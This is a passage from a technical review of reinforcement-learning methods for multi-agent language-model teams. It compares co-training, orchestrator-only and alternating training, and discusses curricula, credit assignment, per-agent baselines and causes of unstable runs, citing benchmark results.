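A shared reward gives a team no reason to work in parallel if one agent can eventually earn the same score. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each attempt at a time limit and reward the team for its score at that point. Suppose the task is to make a program pass 600 tests. One agent passes 100 an hour, while a team spends half an hour planning and then passes 300 an hour. Without a limit, both eventually pass all 600 and get the same reward. With a two-hour limit, the single agent passes 200 and the team passes 450. With a half-hour limit, the single agent passes 50 and the team passes none, so too short a limit discourages teamwork.

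The time limit began at two hours and rose steadily to just over five by step 200. Two attempts that finish within the limit with the same score get the same reward, even if one was faster. In a typical training step, 35% to 50% of attempts reached the limit. The method also needs tasks where partial progress can be scored meaningfully, such as by tests passed, money earned or points in a game.

The rising limit is one of three curricula, rules that change the training conditions as the model learns. Another chooses among 147 training environments. It tracks gᵢ, a running average of the recent changes in environment i's mean reward, and samples the environment with probability proportional to

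exp( |gᵢ| / 0.1 )

An environment with |g| = 0.2 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to come up as one with |g| = 0.1. Because the formula uses the absolute value of g, an environment where performance is getting worse also comes up more often.

The remaining curriculum chooses tasks within an environment. It ranks them by the size of their advantages in recent attempts and mostly samples them in proportion to 1/rank. Tasks that every team solved or every team failed rank last. About a fifth of the attempts used a single agent, so the model also practised working alone.

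### What Avalon's results compare

Zarov and colleagues tested the model on 16 benchmarks held out of training, letting it hire at most zero, two, four or eight specialists on each. The average score across all benchmarks and limits rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% at step 200. This average includes the runs in which the model worked alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in teamwork.

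On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with up to eight specialists. Most of that advantage came from writing more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many as the team, it scored 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, the longer-running agent achieved about four fifths of the team's combined gain.

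The team was much faster, however, averaging 48 minutes per proof problem against 132 for the single agent with extra tokens. These times are calculated by assuming fixed generation speeds and following the longest chain of dependent work, so delays on busy servers don't affect them. Eight agents working independently, with the same model choosing among their answers, also came within a point of the team's average score but took nearly twice as long.

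More specialists did not always help. The team scored higher on the proof benchmark with a limit of four specialists (45.2%) than with a limit of eight. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the eight-specialist team scored 41.6%, below the single agent's 48.3%.

Some evidence suggests that the model had learned to use the team. With up to eight specialists, Avalon-M1-Mini beat its own single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two other models, given the same tools and message board, each did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16. Zarov and colleagues caution that those models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software.

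Zarov and colleagues showed that a model can improve when it trains in every role on one shared advantage, but these comparisons don't show whether the specialists needed training. They included neither a version with frozen specialists nor a single-agent training run with the same amount of computing. Training the CEO alone might have produced a smaller, equal or larger gain.

### One small network in both roles

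Xu and colleagues show more clearly what training adds to a team. They trained their four-billion-parameter model as a lead agent with up to ten parallel subagents per turn, and separately trained the same starting model to work alone. The table gives item-level F1 on WideSearch, a benchmark Moonshot also used for Kimi.

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

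Working as a team added about 11 points before training and 12 after. Training added 8.0 points to the single agent and 8.8 to the team. The two gains are nearly additive, so these scores alone give little evidence that team training taught much beyond what a single agent learns.

Other measurements suggest that the team did learn to coordinate. The untrained team's score began to fall when the team grew to ten subagents, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile so many conflicting reports. The trained team's score kept rising. But training also raised the average number of subagents per task from 7.2 to 14.1 and the total number of turns from 23 to 91, so some of the improvement may come from additional searching.

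Xu and colleagues also put the trained network in one role and the original network in the other. Using the trained network in either role raised the item score by a similar amount, and using it in both was best. For getting whole table rows right, trained subagents mattered more than a trained lead agent. This shows that the network had become better at subtasks, an improvement that orchestrator-only training could not have produced because it keeps the subagents frozen. The experiment doesn't show what orchestrator-only training would have scored, because the trained lead agent had also learned from subagent work.

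*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* uses a method called MATPO to train a planner and a worker that run on the same 14-billion-parameter network. The planner sends the worker one search task at a time. The reward is mostly for the accuracy of the planner's final answer, with a tenth for correctly formed tool calls by both roles. After training, the team scored 42.6% on the text questions of GAIA, compared with 32.2% for a single agent trained with GRPO. On two other search benchmarks, the team scored 2.9 and 7.4 points higher than the single agent. Like Kimi's, this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a team from the benefit of training it.

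### Separate adapters and additions to the team reward

Agents can share a reward without sharing trainable weights. Lu and colleagues arrange their agents in layers, like the units of a neural network, with text passing from each layer to the next. They use no orchestrator and assign no roles. Each agent has its own adapter, which learns from the text that agent writes and the reward for the last agent's answer. Agents that start out identical can learn to behave differently because they occupy different positions and read different messages.

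The trained systems outperformed trained single models and other trained teams on reasoning, knowledge and programming tasks. Large systems sometimes failed when Lu and colleagues trained them from scratch, but became stronger when built up by adding agents to smaller trained systems. One possible reason is that a single reward carries too little information to organise many untrained agents, while new agents can build on a small system that already works.

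DeepSeek instead added more guidance to the team's reward. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an experimental team mode for a model with, according to DeepSeek's launch note, 552 billion weights. A lead agent creates teammates that share its files and exchange messages. The reward is

task performance + collaboration bonus − latency penalty

The bonus favours delegation and communication. The penalty depends on the length of the longest chain of dependent work, computed from token counts and tool times. Unlike Avalon's time limit, it favours the faster of two attempts even when both finish early. It may also discourage some useless conversation, though only messages that lengthen the longest chain increase the penalty.

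In early tests on ProgramBench, where models rebuild programs, the team reached 30.0% after eight hours, compared with 20.4% for the single agent. The comparison uses the best team configuration that DeepSeek observed, so it may overstate the method's advantage. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the teammates' tokens entered the training loss, so it's unclear whether this was co-training.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of ten agents with ten independent agents on eight research and engineering tasks, using the same model, which had some team training. Teams did better on three tasks and tied on three others. Independent agents did better on one, and on the remaining task they led until both groups reached the maximum score.

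Developers can also keep the team's reward simple and change how they divide it among the roles. *From Delegation to Coordination* trains every role and rewards the team only for a correct final answer, but uses written grading criteria to adjust the credit that subagents inherit.

### What subagents can learn from the team's result

Training every role most directly improves the subagents' work on subtasks. A frozen subagent that rarely opens the pages it finds will keep that habit unless the brief corrects it. In Xu and colleagues' system, opening a page rose from 34% to 47% of the subagents' tool calls during training, and the rest were searches. This change is desirable because search results show only short extracts.

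Developers could also improve that skill by training the subagents separately on searches with known answers. Co-training has the added advantage of favouring reports that this particular orchestrator can use. A report can be accurate and still fail if the orchestrator overlooks the important figure. In the drug-maker example, a grader that checked only the figures would score reports with and without units equally. Grading by the team's outcome would score the reports with units higher, because the orchestrator makes fewer mistakes when it has the units.

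The form of a worker's report affects the result. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* found that performance improved when each worker had to finish with a summary, because a worker's raw output could end in an unfinished tool call or distract the planner with its reasoning. Performance also improved when the worker's prompt included the user's original question. But the developers made both changes by hand, and an orchestrator with frozen subagents could learn to make much the same changes through its briefs. Co-training has the clearest advantage when the orchestrator can't describe in advance what it will need.

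Some problems also require both roles to change. In the same experiments, the planner sometimes noticed an error in a worker's report but accepted it anyway. The report was formatted as a user's message, which may have made the planner too deferential. Orchestrator-only training could teach the planner to be more sceptical. Co-training could also teach workers to mark doubtful findings and the planner to check those findings, which only helps if both roles follow the convention.

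Avalon's teams developed working habits of this kind. When they built software from scratch, the share of plans that divided the program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Across training, the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. This arrangement needs a CEO that hires reviewers, specialists that give useful criticism and a builder that acts on it. Zarov and colleagues rewarded all of them together, but they didn't run a comparison that trained only the CEO and froze the other roles, so they can't rule out that a trained CEO would have obtained much of the same behaviour through its instructions.

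## Training the roles in turn or in stages

Developers can also train in phases, updating some roles while the others stay frozen. This is meant to avoid the non-stationarity of co-training while still letting the subagents improve. Designs differ in which roles they freeze, how long they freeze them, and what ends a phase.

| Design | Held fixed | For how long | What prompts the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
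| Subagents first, then the orchestrator | The orchestrator, then the subagents | One long stage each | The end of the subagents' training |
| Alternating | Whichever role is not learning | From one update to several passes through the tasks | A preset number of updates or passes |
| Refreshed checkpoint | The subagents' weights | One interval | The end of the interval, when newer weights replace them |
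| Co-training, then freezing | Nothing at first, then the subagents | The rest of training | The end of the joint stage |

Most published examples have one planner and one executor, not an orchestrator with parallel subagents. The planner writes instructions, and the executor carries them out and gives the final answer.

### Subagents first

Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, trained a system that answers questions by searching text and images. They first trained the executor, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow plans from a frozen 8-billion-parameter planner. The executor's reward was 70% for correct answers and 30% for valid tool calls and formatting. They then froze the executor and trained the planner, adding summaries of earlier searches to its context. The planner's reward was 70% for the final answer and 20% for the executor's answer before the planner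 reviewed it. The remaining 10% was for formatting and for requesting a second attempt only when the executor's answer was wrong.

The planner also kept learning during testing. It worked through the test questions in batches, and after each batch the program updated the planner on the graded results while the executor stayed frozen. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks with images and four with text only.

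| Configuration | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained executor, no planner | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| Untrained 32-billion-weight planner | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained 8-billion-weight planner | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| The same, still learning during testing | 53.6% | 53.5% |

The trained planner beat an untrained one four times its size by 2.4 points with images and 1.7 on text. Learning during testing added another 2.6 points with images and 3.2 on text. (The paper's discussion swaps these two gains, but the individual scores give them in this order.) Qiao and colleagues credit the 2.4 and 1.7 points to alternating training, but the executor had already been trained, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the planner's training stage. They trained each role only once before testing, and they didn't try the opposite order or train both roles together.

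Training the executor first makes sense because a weak executor can make good plans look bad. Even with a trained executor, the planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's had. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the planner's less direct feedback.

The drawback is that the executor practises only on the plans of an untrained planner. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the planner assigns only addition and subtraction. An executor trained on those subtasks remains poor at everything else, which then limits the planner too. A second round of executor training would help if the planner had started to assign harder work by then, but Qiao and colleagues gave their executor only one round.

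### Taking turns

Wan and colleagues trained two copies of a model in repeated rounds, one to plan solutions to mathematics problems and one to carry them out. They trained each copy while the other was frozen, starting with the executor. Before each turn, they selected problems that the current pair solved between 20% and 80% of the time. This matched the difficulty to the current abilities of both roles, and fewer groups of attempts received identical scores. They trained two Llama models for three rounds and Qwen2.5-7B for ten.

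With Qwen2.5-7B, the pair averaged 53.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained to write a plan and then a solution averaged 50.8%, and the untrained model averaged 50.2%. The pair beat the untrained model on only three benchmarks, and most of the gain came from two small ones with 30 and 40 problems. It did slightly worse on the other four. The single trained model beat the pair by 2.2 points at judging which of two answers was better. These experiments give only modest support for alternating training, and they don't compare it with training both copies at once.

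*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner and an executor that share one network, switching between them after every update. In the planner's turn, the program samples several plans for a task and runs the executor on each. The executor always picks its most probable token, so differences in score reflect the plans and not random variation in the executor's choices. In the executor's turn, the program keeps the best of those plans and compares several attempts to carry it out. Training the executor on a randomly chosen plan instead lowered success by about 2.5 points.

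When Jin and colleagues updated both roles at the same time instead of in turn, success fell from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They conclude that freezing one role removes the non-stationarity. But when the roles share a network, the other role is masked rather than frozen. The gain from updating in turn could equally come from the cleaner comparisons, or from computing each update after the previous one has taken effect.

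Wan and colleagues got a different result when they let their two roles hold a longer conversation and switched to a shared network that learned both roles at once. This network converged noticeably faster than separate networks did. The test used only 133 problems, though, and every version eventually solved nearly all of them. It also changed both weight sharing and the timing of updates, so it doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' result.

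A role that has been frozen may need time to adjust when its turn to be trained comes. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that one reward dropped temporarily while a planner and an executor were trained in stages. It tentatively attributes the drop to the planner adapting to what the executor could do. The reward for the whole task kept rising.

*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) estimates that alternating updates to separate networks would roughly double the resources needed for training. This is plausible because rollouts take up most of the training time and each rollout trains only one role.

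### Replacing the checkpoint, and freezing late

Developers who train only the orchestrator can also copy its latest weights into the frozen subagents at intervals during training. Kimi K2.5's training replaced the subagents once, switching from small ones to larger ones, but it used a different model rather than a copy of the orchestrator. Copying the weights after every update makes the subagents a live copy of the orchestrator with their tokens masked from the loss, while never copying them is ordinary orchestrator-only training.

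Longer intervals between subagent updates let developers test a new checkpoint in the subagent role before adopting it. If the team does worse on held-out tasks with the new checkpoint, the developers can keep the old subagents, whereas subagents that always use the latest weights would already have changed.

*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) trains two agents in alternating turns, one that sets tasks and an executor that solves them. In each round, it compares the executor being trained with a frozen copy from the end of the previous round, then replaces that copy for the next round. This requires storing only one extra checkpoint.

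Developers can also train every role together at first and then freeze the subagents, as in one experiment with a system called M-GRPO. The subagents can learn basic skills and how to write useful reports in the joint stage, and the orchestrator can then finish training with the same subagents it will have after release. If the roles started on a shared network, freezing the subagents means that developers have to store and run a second set of weights.

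Freezing the subagents late also locks in any weaknesses they still have. *Multi²* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, Glider, for this. Once Glider starts learning from live attempts, it mainly updates its planner, so its largely fixed executor has little chance to correct its own failures. *Multi²* instead trains the planner on examples and the executor by reinforcement learning.

### A convention that neither role can change alone

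Training one role at a time can leave a team stuck. Suppose there are two conventions, A and B, for marking doubtful findings in a report. The subagents write using one of them, and the orchestrator reads the report assuming either the same one or the other. The table gives the team's average score for each combination.

| | Subagents use A | Subagents use B |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator uses A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
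| Orchestrator uses B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If both start with A, the team scores 0.6. While only the orchestrator is being trained, the score drops to 0.1 whenever it tries B, so the update discourages B. When the subagents are trained next, the orchestrator is still using A, so trying B lowers the score just as much. The team stays at 0.6 however many rounds it trains, although it would score 0.9 if both used B.

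Team decision theory, which studies decision-makers who share a goal but have different information, calls a set of policies person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's expected result by changing only their own policy. The best possible set always meets this condition, but worse ones can too, such as A with A. Wan and colleagues arrive at the same condition without using the term. They treat alternating training as optimizing one set of coordinates at a time, and conclude that it settles where no change to a single role can improve the reward.

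The orchestrator can sometimes escape this trap by writing "use convention B" in its briefs. If the frozen subagents follow that instruction, changing the orchestrator's behavior also changes theirs. The trap is therefore most serious for habits that a brief can't easily control, or that the orchestrator has never described in one.

### Why co-training can get stuck too

Co-training allows both roles to change in the same update, but this doesn't guarantee that they will reach B. Let p be the probability that the orchestrator uses B and q the probability that the subagents do, with each side choosing independently. The expected reward is

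J = 0.6(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.9pq + 0.1[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]
= 0.6 − 0.5p − 0.5q + 1.3pq

and its slope in p is 1.3q − 0.5. The orchestrator gains from using B more often only if q is above 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385. The same threshold applies to the subagents, with p in place of q.

Suppose each role uses B 5% of the time. Both use it together in only one attempt in 400, and that attempt scores 0.9. An orchestrator that uses B is paired with subagents using A 95% of the time, so it averages 0.14, compared with 0.575 when it uses A. Co-training therefore pushes both roles back towards A, even though it reinforces the rare success.

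A shared network has the same problem, even if it always changes both roles by the same amount. With p = q = x, the expected reward is 0.6 − x + 1.3x². It falls to 0.41 at x = 0.385 and returns to 0.6 only at x = 0.77.

If both roles start above the threshold, co-training and alternating training both reach B. If they start on opposite sides of it, the training order matters. Suppose the orchestrator uses B 60% of the time and the subagents use it 20% of the time. If the subagents train first, their slope is +0.28, so they move to B, the orchestrator follows, and the team reaches 0.9. If the orchestrator trains first, its slope is −0.24, so it moves to A, the subagents follow, and the team ends at 0.6. In co-training, the two roles initially move in opposite directions, and the result depends on which learns faster.

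A more direct remedy is to start with prompts or supervised examples that use B, so that both roles are above the threshold before reinforcement learning begins. Wan and colleagues did something similar for their conversational version, first fine-tuning the model on about 800 examples of the two roles working together.

### What sequential updates guarantee

Updating roles one after another does protect against a different failure, in which each role makes a change that is sensible on its own but the changes clash. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each draw a random number around a mean they can adjust. The reward is the product of the two numbers, so means of −0.25 and 0.25 give an expected reward of −0.0625.

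In their example, each update can move an agent's mean by at most 1. Given the other's current mean, the first agent should move its mean up and the second should move its mean down. If both take the largest step at once, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent instead waits for the first to reach 0.75, it should move up too, to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. Small simultaneous steps would have been safe at first, since steps of 0.1 raise the expected reward to −0.0225.

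Kuba and colleagues prove that a sequence of such updates never lowers the team's expected reward, whatever order the agents take. If J is the expected reward,

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σₘ (Lₘ − C·Dₘ)

Lₘ is the estimated gain from agent m's new policy, given the new policies of the agents updated before it. Dₘ measures the largest change in that agent's choices in any situation, and C is a constant that penalises large changes. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes its term zero. So if each agent chooses the policy that maximises its own term, no term is negative and the total can't fall.

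The proof assumes that all agents have the same reward and that each can change its policy without changing anyone else's. It also assumes that advantages are known exactly and that every action has a minimum probability. Even under these assumptions, the permitted policy updates can be tiny. For example, if rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay and the largest advantage is 1, C is 39,600.

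The practical algorithm, Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO), therefore estimates the advantages and limits each update by clipping, much as PPO does. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later presented a more general theory that covers HAPPO's clipped objective, with agents updated one at a time in random order.

Language-model teams meet these conditions only in part. In Jin and colleagues' system, the roles share a network, so no role can change alone. Wan and colleagues' two copies can change separately, but their rewards differ slightly because the planner loses points if it gives the answer itself. The guarantee also doesn't determine how good the final result will be. In the A/B example, a team that stays at 0.6 throughout training satisfies it.

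## How each kind of training run becomes unstable

In an unstable run, the score swings or falls, sometimes without recovering. This differs from settling on the worse of two conventions, which can be stable. Co-training can become unstable because each role's partners keep changing, because some roles are used mostly in attempts that go badly, and because a shared score gives little information about any one report. In orchestrator-only training, the subagents are frozen, so the orchestrator's partners don't change. However, its briefs can drift away from what the subagents handle well, or come to depend on one subagent's quirks.

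### Partners that keep changing

In co-training, updating one agent can change which action is best for the others in the same situation. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that this non-stationarity is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies (how they choose actions).

Suppose an orchestrator's short briefs succeed 60% of the time and its detailed briefs 50%. The next update shifts the orchestrator towards short briefs, but it also makes the subagents better at following detailed instructions, so the success rate of detailed briefs rises to 70%. The orchestrator has moved in the wrong direction, and only new attempts can correct it. The correction is delayed further if training uses attempts that began under older weights, as it does for Avalon-M1.

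*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected score can change while its own policy stays the same. Developers can check for this by saving a copy of the orchestrator, running it at intervals with the newest subagents, and logging its score. If the saved copy's score falls while the current team's score rises, the roles are adapting to each other successfully. If both fall, the subagents are probably changing in ways that the orchestrator can't keep up with.

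The usual remedy is to make each update smaller and base it on more data. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested several such measures on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Training for 15 passes over each batch of games consistently gave worse policies than 5 or 10 passes. Using the whole batch for each update worked best on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four failed on every map they selected. Tight clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully move a probability, slowed learning on several maps but made the final results steadier. Yu, Velu and colleagues hypothesize that fewer passes and tighter clipping help by limiting how much the agents' policies change at once.

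In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) removed clipping from PPO on six maps, and it performed poorly on all of them. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down.

PPO trains a value network to predict the score from each situation, and those predictions go out of date when the other agents change. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network and instead compares attempts by roughly the same version of the team. Reusing old attempts for many updates is still risky under either method.

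### One baseline for unequal roles

Feng and colleagues show that GRPO's group average can be a poor baseline for an individual role. In their search team, a verifier agent decides whether the team has enough evidence. If it does, the verifier calls an answer agent. If not, it calls a search agent to write a query. Attempts that are going badly are likely to need more searches, so the search agent may do much of its work in attempts that fail.

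Suppose the team attempts a question five times and succeeds four times. The search agent writes one query in one of the successes and three in the failure, and the other three attempts need no search. The group's mean reward is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. But the search agent's four queries have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Search agent's outputs | Advantage with the group's baseline | Advantage with its own baseline |
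|---|---|---|
| One query in a success | +0.5 | +1.73 |
| Three queries in the failure | −2 each | −0.58 each |
| Average | −1.38 | 0 |
| Average of the squares | 3.06 | 1 |

With the group's baseline, the update pushes down the probability of most of what the search agent wrote, including any good queries in the failed attempt. This constant push cancels out over many batches, because a model can't make all its possible outputs less likely at once, but in a single update it adds noise and makes the gradient larger.

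Feng and colleagues work out how much larger. Let zₖ be the gradient from one output of agent k before the advantage multiplies it, and gₖ the gradient afterwards. Let μ and σ be the group's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ the same quantities over agent k's own outputs. Then

E‖gₖ‖² = E‖zₖ‖² · [σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ² + Δₖ

Δₖ corrects for any correlation between the size of zₖ and the squared advantage, and the researchers expect this correction to be small. The fraction, which is 3.06 in the example, grows when an agent's average reward is far from the group's or when its rewards vary more than the group's do.

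Dr. MAS fixes this by subtracting μₖ and dividing by σₖ instead, which makes the fraction exactly 1 for every agent. Both count each attempt once for every output the agent wrote in it. This also assigns responsibility sensibly. If the search agent works only in failed attempts, its rewards are all the same and it gets no update. The verifier, which decided to call the search agent and also worked in the successful attempts, still gets one.

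The instability appears as spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, when developers plot it separately for each agent. In a run with three separate Qwen2.5-3B networks, all three agents had spikes, and the search agent had the largest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN ("not a number"). The multi-agent team learned to stop calling the search agent.

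The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per question. The mathematics team has one agent that solves the problem and another that checks the solution.

| Task and model | Networks | Single agent | Team, group's baseline | Team, per-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
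| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The per-agent baseline raised the average in all eight cases, usually by 1 to 5 points. The relative gain on search was 15.2%, but it falls to 4.8% without the one configuration that collapsed. In that configuration, using a per-agent mean alone raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1, and using a per-agent standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9. Feng and colleagues infer that the agents differ more in the spread of their advantages than in the average.

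Their formula is better at explaining how the instability could start than how large it became. The fraction has a limit in a group of fixed size, although they argue that it can grow without one. A reward in a group of N attempts is never more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the fraction is at most N − 1. The search runs used groups of five, so the fraction was at most 4 and could at most double the gradient norm. Most of a rise to over 80 must therefore come from zₖ, the gradient before it is multiplied by the advantage. Perhaps a few oversized updates damaged the search agent's writing, which then produced larger gradients and still larger updates. Reused data may also have contributed, because the search runs used five update iterations, whereas the mathematics runs trained only on text from the current weights.

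In Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues gave nine agents the same advantage and still improved the team. This conflicts less with these results than it first appears to, because their agents share a network and none of the shared networks in the table collapsed. They also cap the gradient norm at 1 for each group of parameters, which keeps a spike from causing an outsized step, although the direction of the step is still noisy.

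A per-agent baseline can't add information that the attempts don't contain. If a subagent writes twenty reports across two attempts, there are still only two independent rewards. Averaging over instances, as Xu and colleagues do, stops those twenty reports from dominating the update, but the estimate still depends on two team results.

### Correct reports in failing teams

Even with well-behaved gradients, a team reward is a noisy measure of one subagent's work. Suppose a team succeeds only if every subagent's report is correct, and each is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A team of n subagents then succeeds with probability 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ when a given subagent's report is correct, and always fails when that report is wrong.

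| Subagents | Team success rate | Success after a correct report | Success after a wrong report | Attempts needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 0% | About 3 |
| 4 | 24% | 34% | 0% | About 11 |
| 8 | 6% | 8% | 0% | About 64 |

The last column gives the number of attempts at which the expected difference is twice its standard error. When a report is correct, the team still fails 30% of the time in a team of two and 92% of the time in a team of eight. Training then discourages the correct report, or ignores it if every attempt in the group failed. Correct reports still do better on average than wrong ones, but the difference shrinks as the team grows. Dividing by the standard deviation offsets only part of this decrease. After the division, the average advantages are about +0.42 for correct reports and −0.98 for wrong ones in a team of two, and +0.11 and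 −0.25 in a team of eight.

With eight subagents and 16 attempts per task, every attempt fails in 39% of groups, so those groups provide no signal. In the logs, this failure appears as a flat score and a large share of discarded groups, possibly with no gradient spikes.

Duplicated work causes the opposite problem. If one correct report is enough for success, a team of eight still succeeds 99.98% of the time when a particular subagent's report is wrong. That subagent could stop working with almost no effect on its advantage.

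When many decisions share one final reward, each decision's effect becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the attempt grows longer. Zhang calls this general pattern credit diffusion and argues for it qualitatively, without deriving a rate. The two examples show that the rate depends on how the subtasks combine.

Sharing a network makes the problem less severe. If only one of the eight subagents improves from 0.70 to 0.75, the team's success rate rises from 5.8% to 6.2%. If all eight share weights and improve together, it rises to 10.0%. A habit that helps every subagent is therefore much easier to learn from the team's score than a skill that only one of them needs.

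Developers can respond by collecting more attempts, choosing tasks that give partial scores, or estimating each role's contribution. Zarov and colleagues describe an "Uneasy Triangle" of long attempts, many agents and many kinds of task, each of which makes the gradient noisier. Across their 147 environments, the starting batch of 200 groups averaged fewer than two groups per environment, and the largest batch, with 900 groups, averaged about six.

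### The reply from cooperative games

Results from cooperative games suggest that a shared reward can work despite this noise. In independent PPO, the agents share a network and all receive the team's reward, but each agent treats the others as part of its environment and predicts the score from its own observations alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO did significantly better on three difficult StarCraft maps than QMIX, which learns how the agents' individual values combine into the team's value. Yu and colleagues later tested both methods on 23 maps, and independent PPO's median win rate matched or beat that of QMIX on 21. On one hard map, with six units against eight, independent PPO won 84% of games and QMIX won 9%.

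MAPPO is a version of PPO whose value network can use information from the whole game during training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that it performed far worse than independent PPO on some maps. Yu and colleagues gave its value network different inputs and found the two methods nearly equal, a result that *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent* (2024) describes as typical.

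In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, independent PPO's average score fell from 24.0 points with two players to 20.8 with five, while MAPPO's fell from 23.9 to 23.0. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that independent PPO can settle on a poor joint choice in a version of the stag hunt, where an agent that tries to cooperate alone incurs a penalty. This problem doesn't seem to arise on the StarCraft maps, perhaps because the agents can coordinate in a series of easier steps.

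These results support a shared reward more directly than a shared advantage. Independent PPO's value network makes a new prediction for each agent at each step, so the advantage can differ between agents and between steps even though every agent receives the same reward. Training language models on a single advantage removes this variation, which helped the game-playing agents.

Other differences limit the comparison. Yu and colleagues note that their agents chose from a fixed set of actions and that nearly all had identical roles. In their football tests, agents received frequent rewards during play. A language-model team has an orchestrator and subagents with different jobs, which communicate in free text and may get one score after hours of work. Zhang adds that an orchestrator can choose the number of agents, which is fixed in advance in the games. Avalon-M1 is better evidence for language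 models than the games are, but it comes from one training run with a shared network and very large batches.

### Briefs that frozen subagents can't use

When only the orchestrator learns, the other models stay the same, but the briefs it writes for them can drift away from the kind they handle well. This risk is greatest when part of the reward depends on the brief itself, regardless of whether it helped.

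Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner whose written reasoning goes to a frozen executor, which writes a program or answers a mathematics problem. They used a reward model to score the quality of the reasoning without access to the executor's output. They also measured the reasoning's uplift, which is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. The table gives average results on four programming benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and executor.

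| Reward used to train the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.5% |
| Executor's result | 52.3% |
| Executor's result + quality | 51.6% |
| Quality × uplift | 52.7% |
| Executor's result + quality × uplift | 54.9% |

Adding only the quality score to the executor's result made the planner worse than training on the executor's result alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 65.9%, below the untrained planner's 68.9%. Han and colleagues explain that reasoning can look coherent and plausible while being too abstract, misleading or poorly suited to the executor's prompt. Multiplying quality by uplift, the change in the executor's success rate, removes the quality reward for such reasoning and turns it into a penalty if the success rate falls. Uplift can't replace the executor's result, though, because reasoning that raises the success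 rate from 10% to 30% still usually leads to a wrong program.

A quality score that rises in the logs while uplift stays flat would be a clear warning. The length of the briefs is also worth watching. Training on the executor's result alone lengthened the average reasoning from 128 to 166 tokens. With the full reward, the reasoning averaged 136 tokens and the system solved more problems, so the extra length wasn't necessary.

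### Fitting to one subagent

An orchestrator can also overfit to the subagent it trains with. In the drug-maker example, suppose the frozen subagent states units only when a brief ends with "in millions of dollars". The orchestrator could learn to end every brief that way, and a different subagent might then convert figures unnecessarily. The score with the training subagent would keep rising, so developers would see the problem only by testing with another subagent.

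Han and colleagues studied the related risk that training fits a single chance outcome. They estimated uplift from one, three or five comparisons, each running the same frozen executor with and without the planner's reasoning. If the executor solves a problem half the time and the reasoning has no effect, a single comparison still shows a gain or a loss half the time. The typical error in the estimated uplift is then 0.71 with one comparison, 0.41 with three and 0.32 with five.

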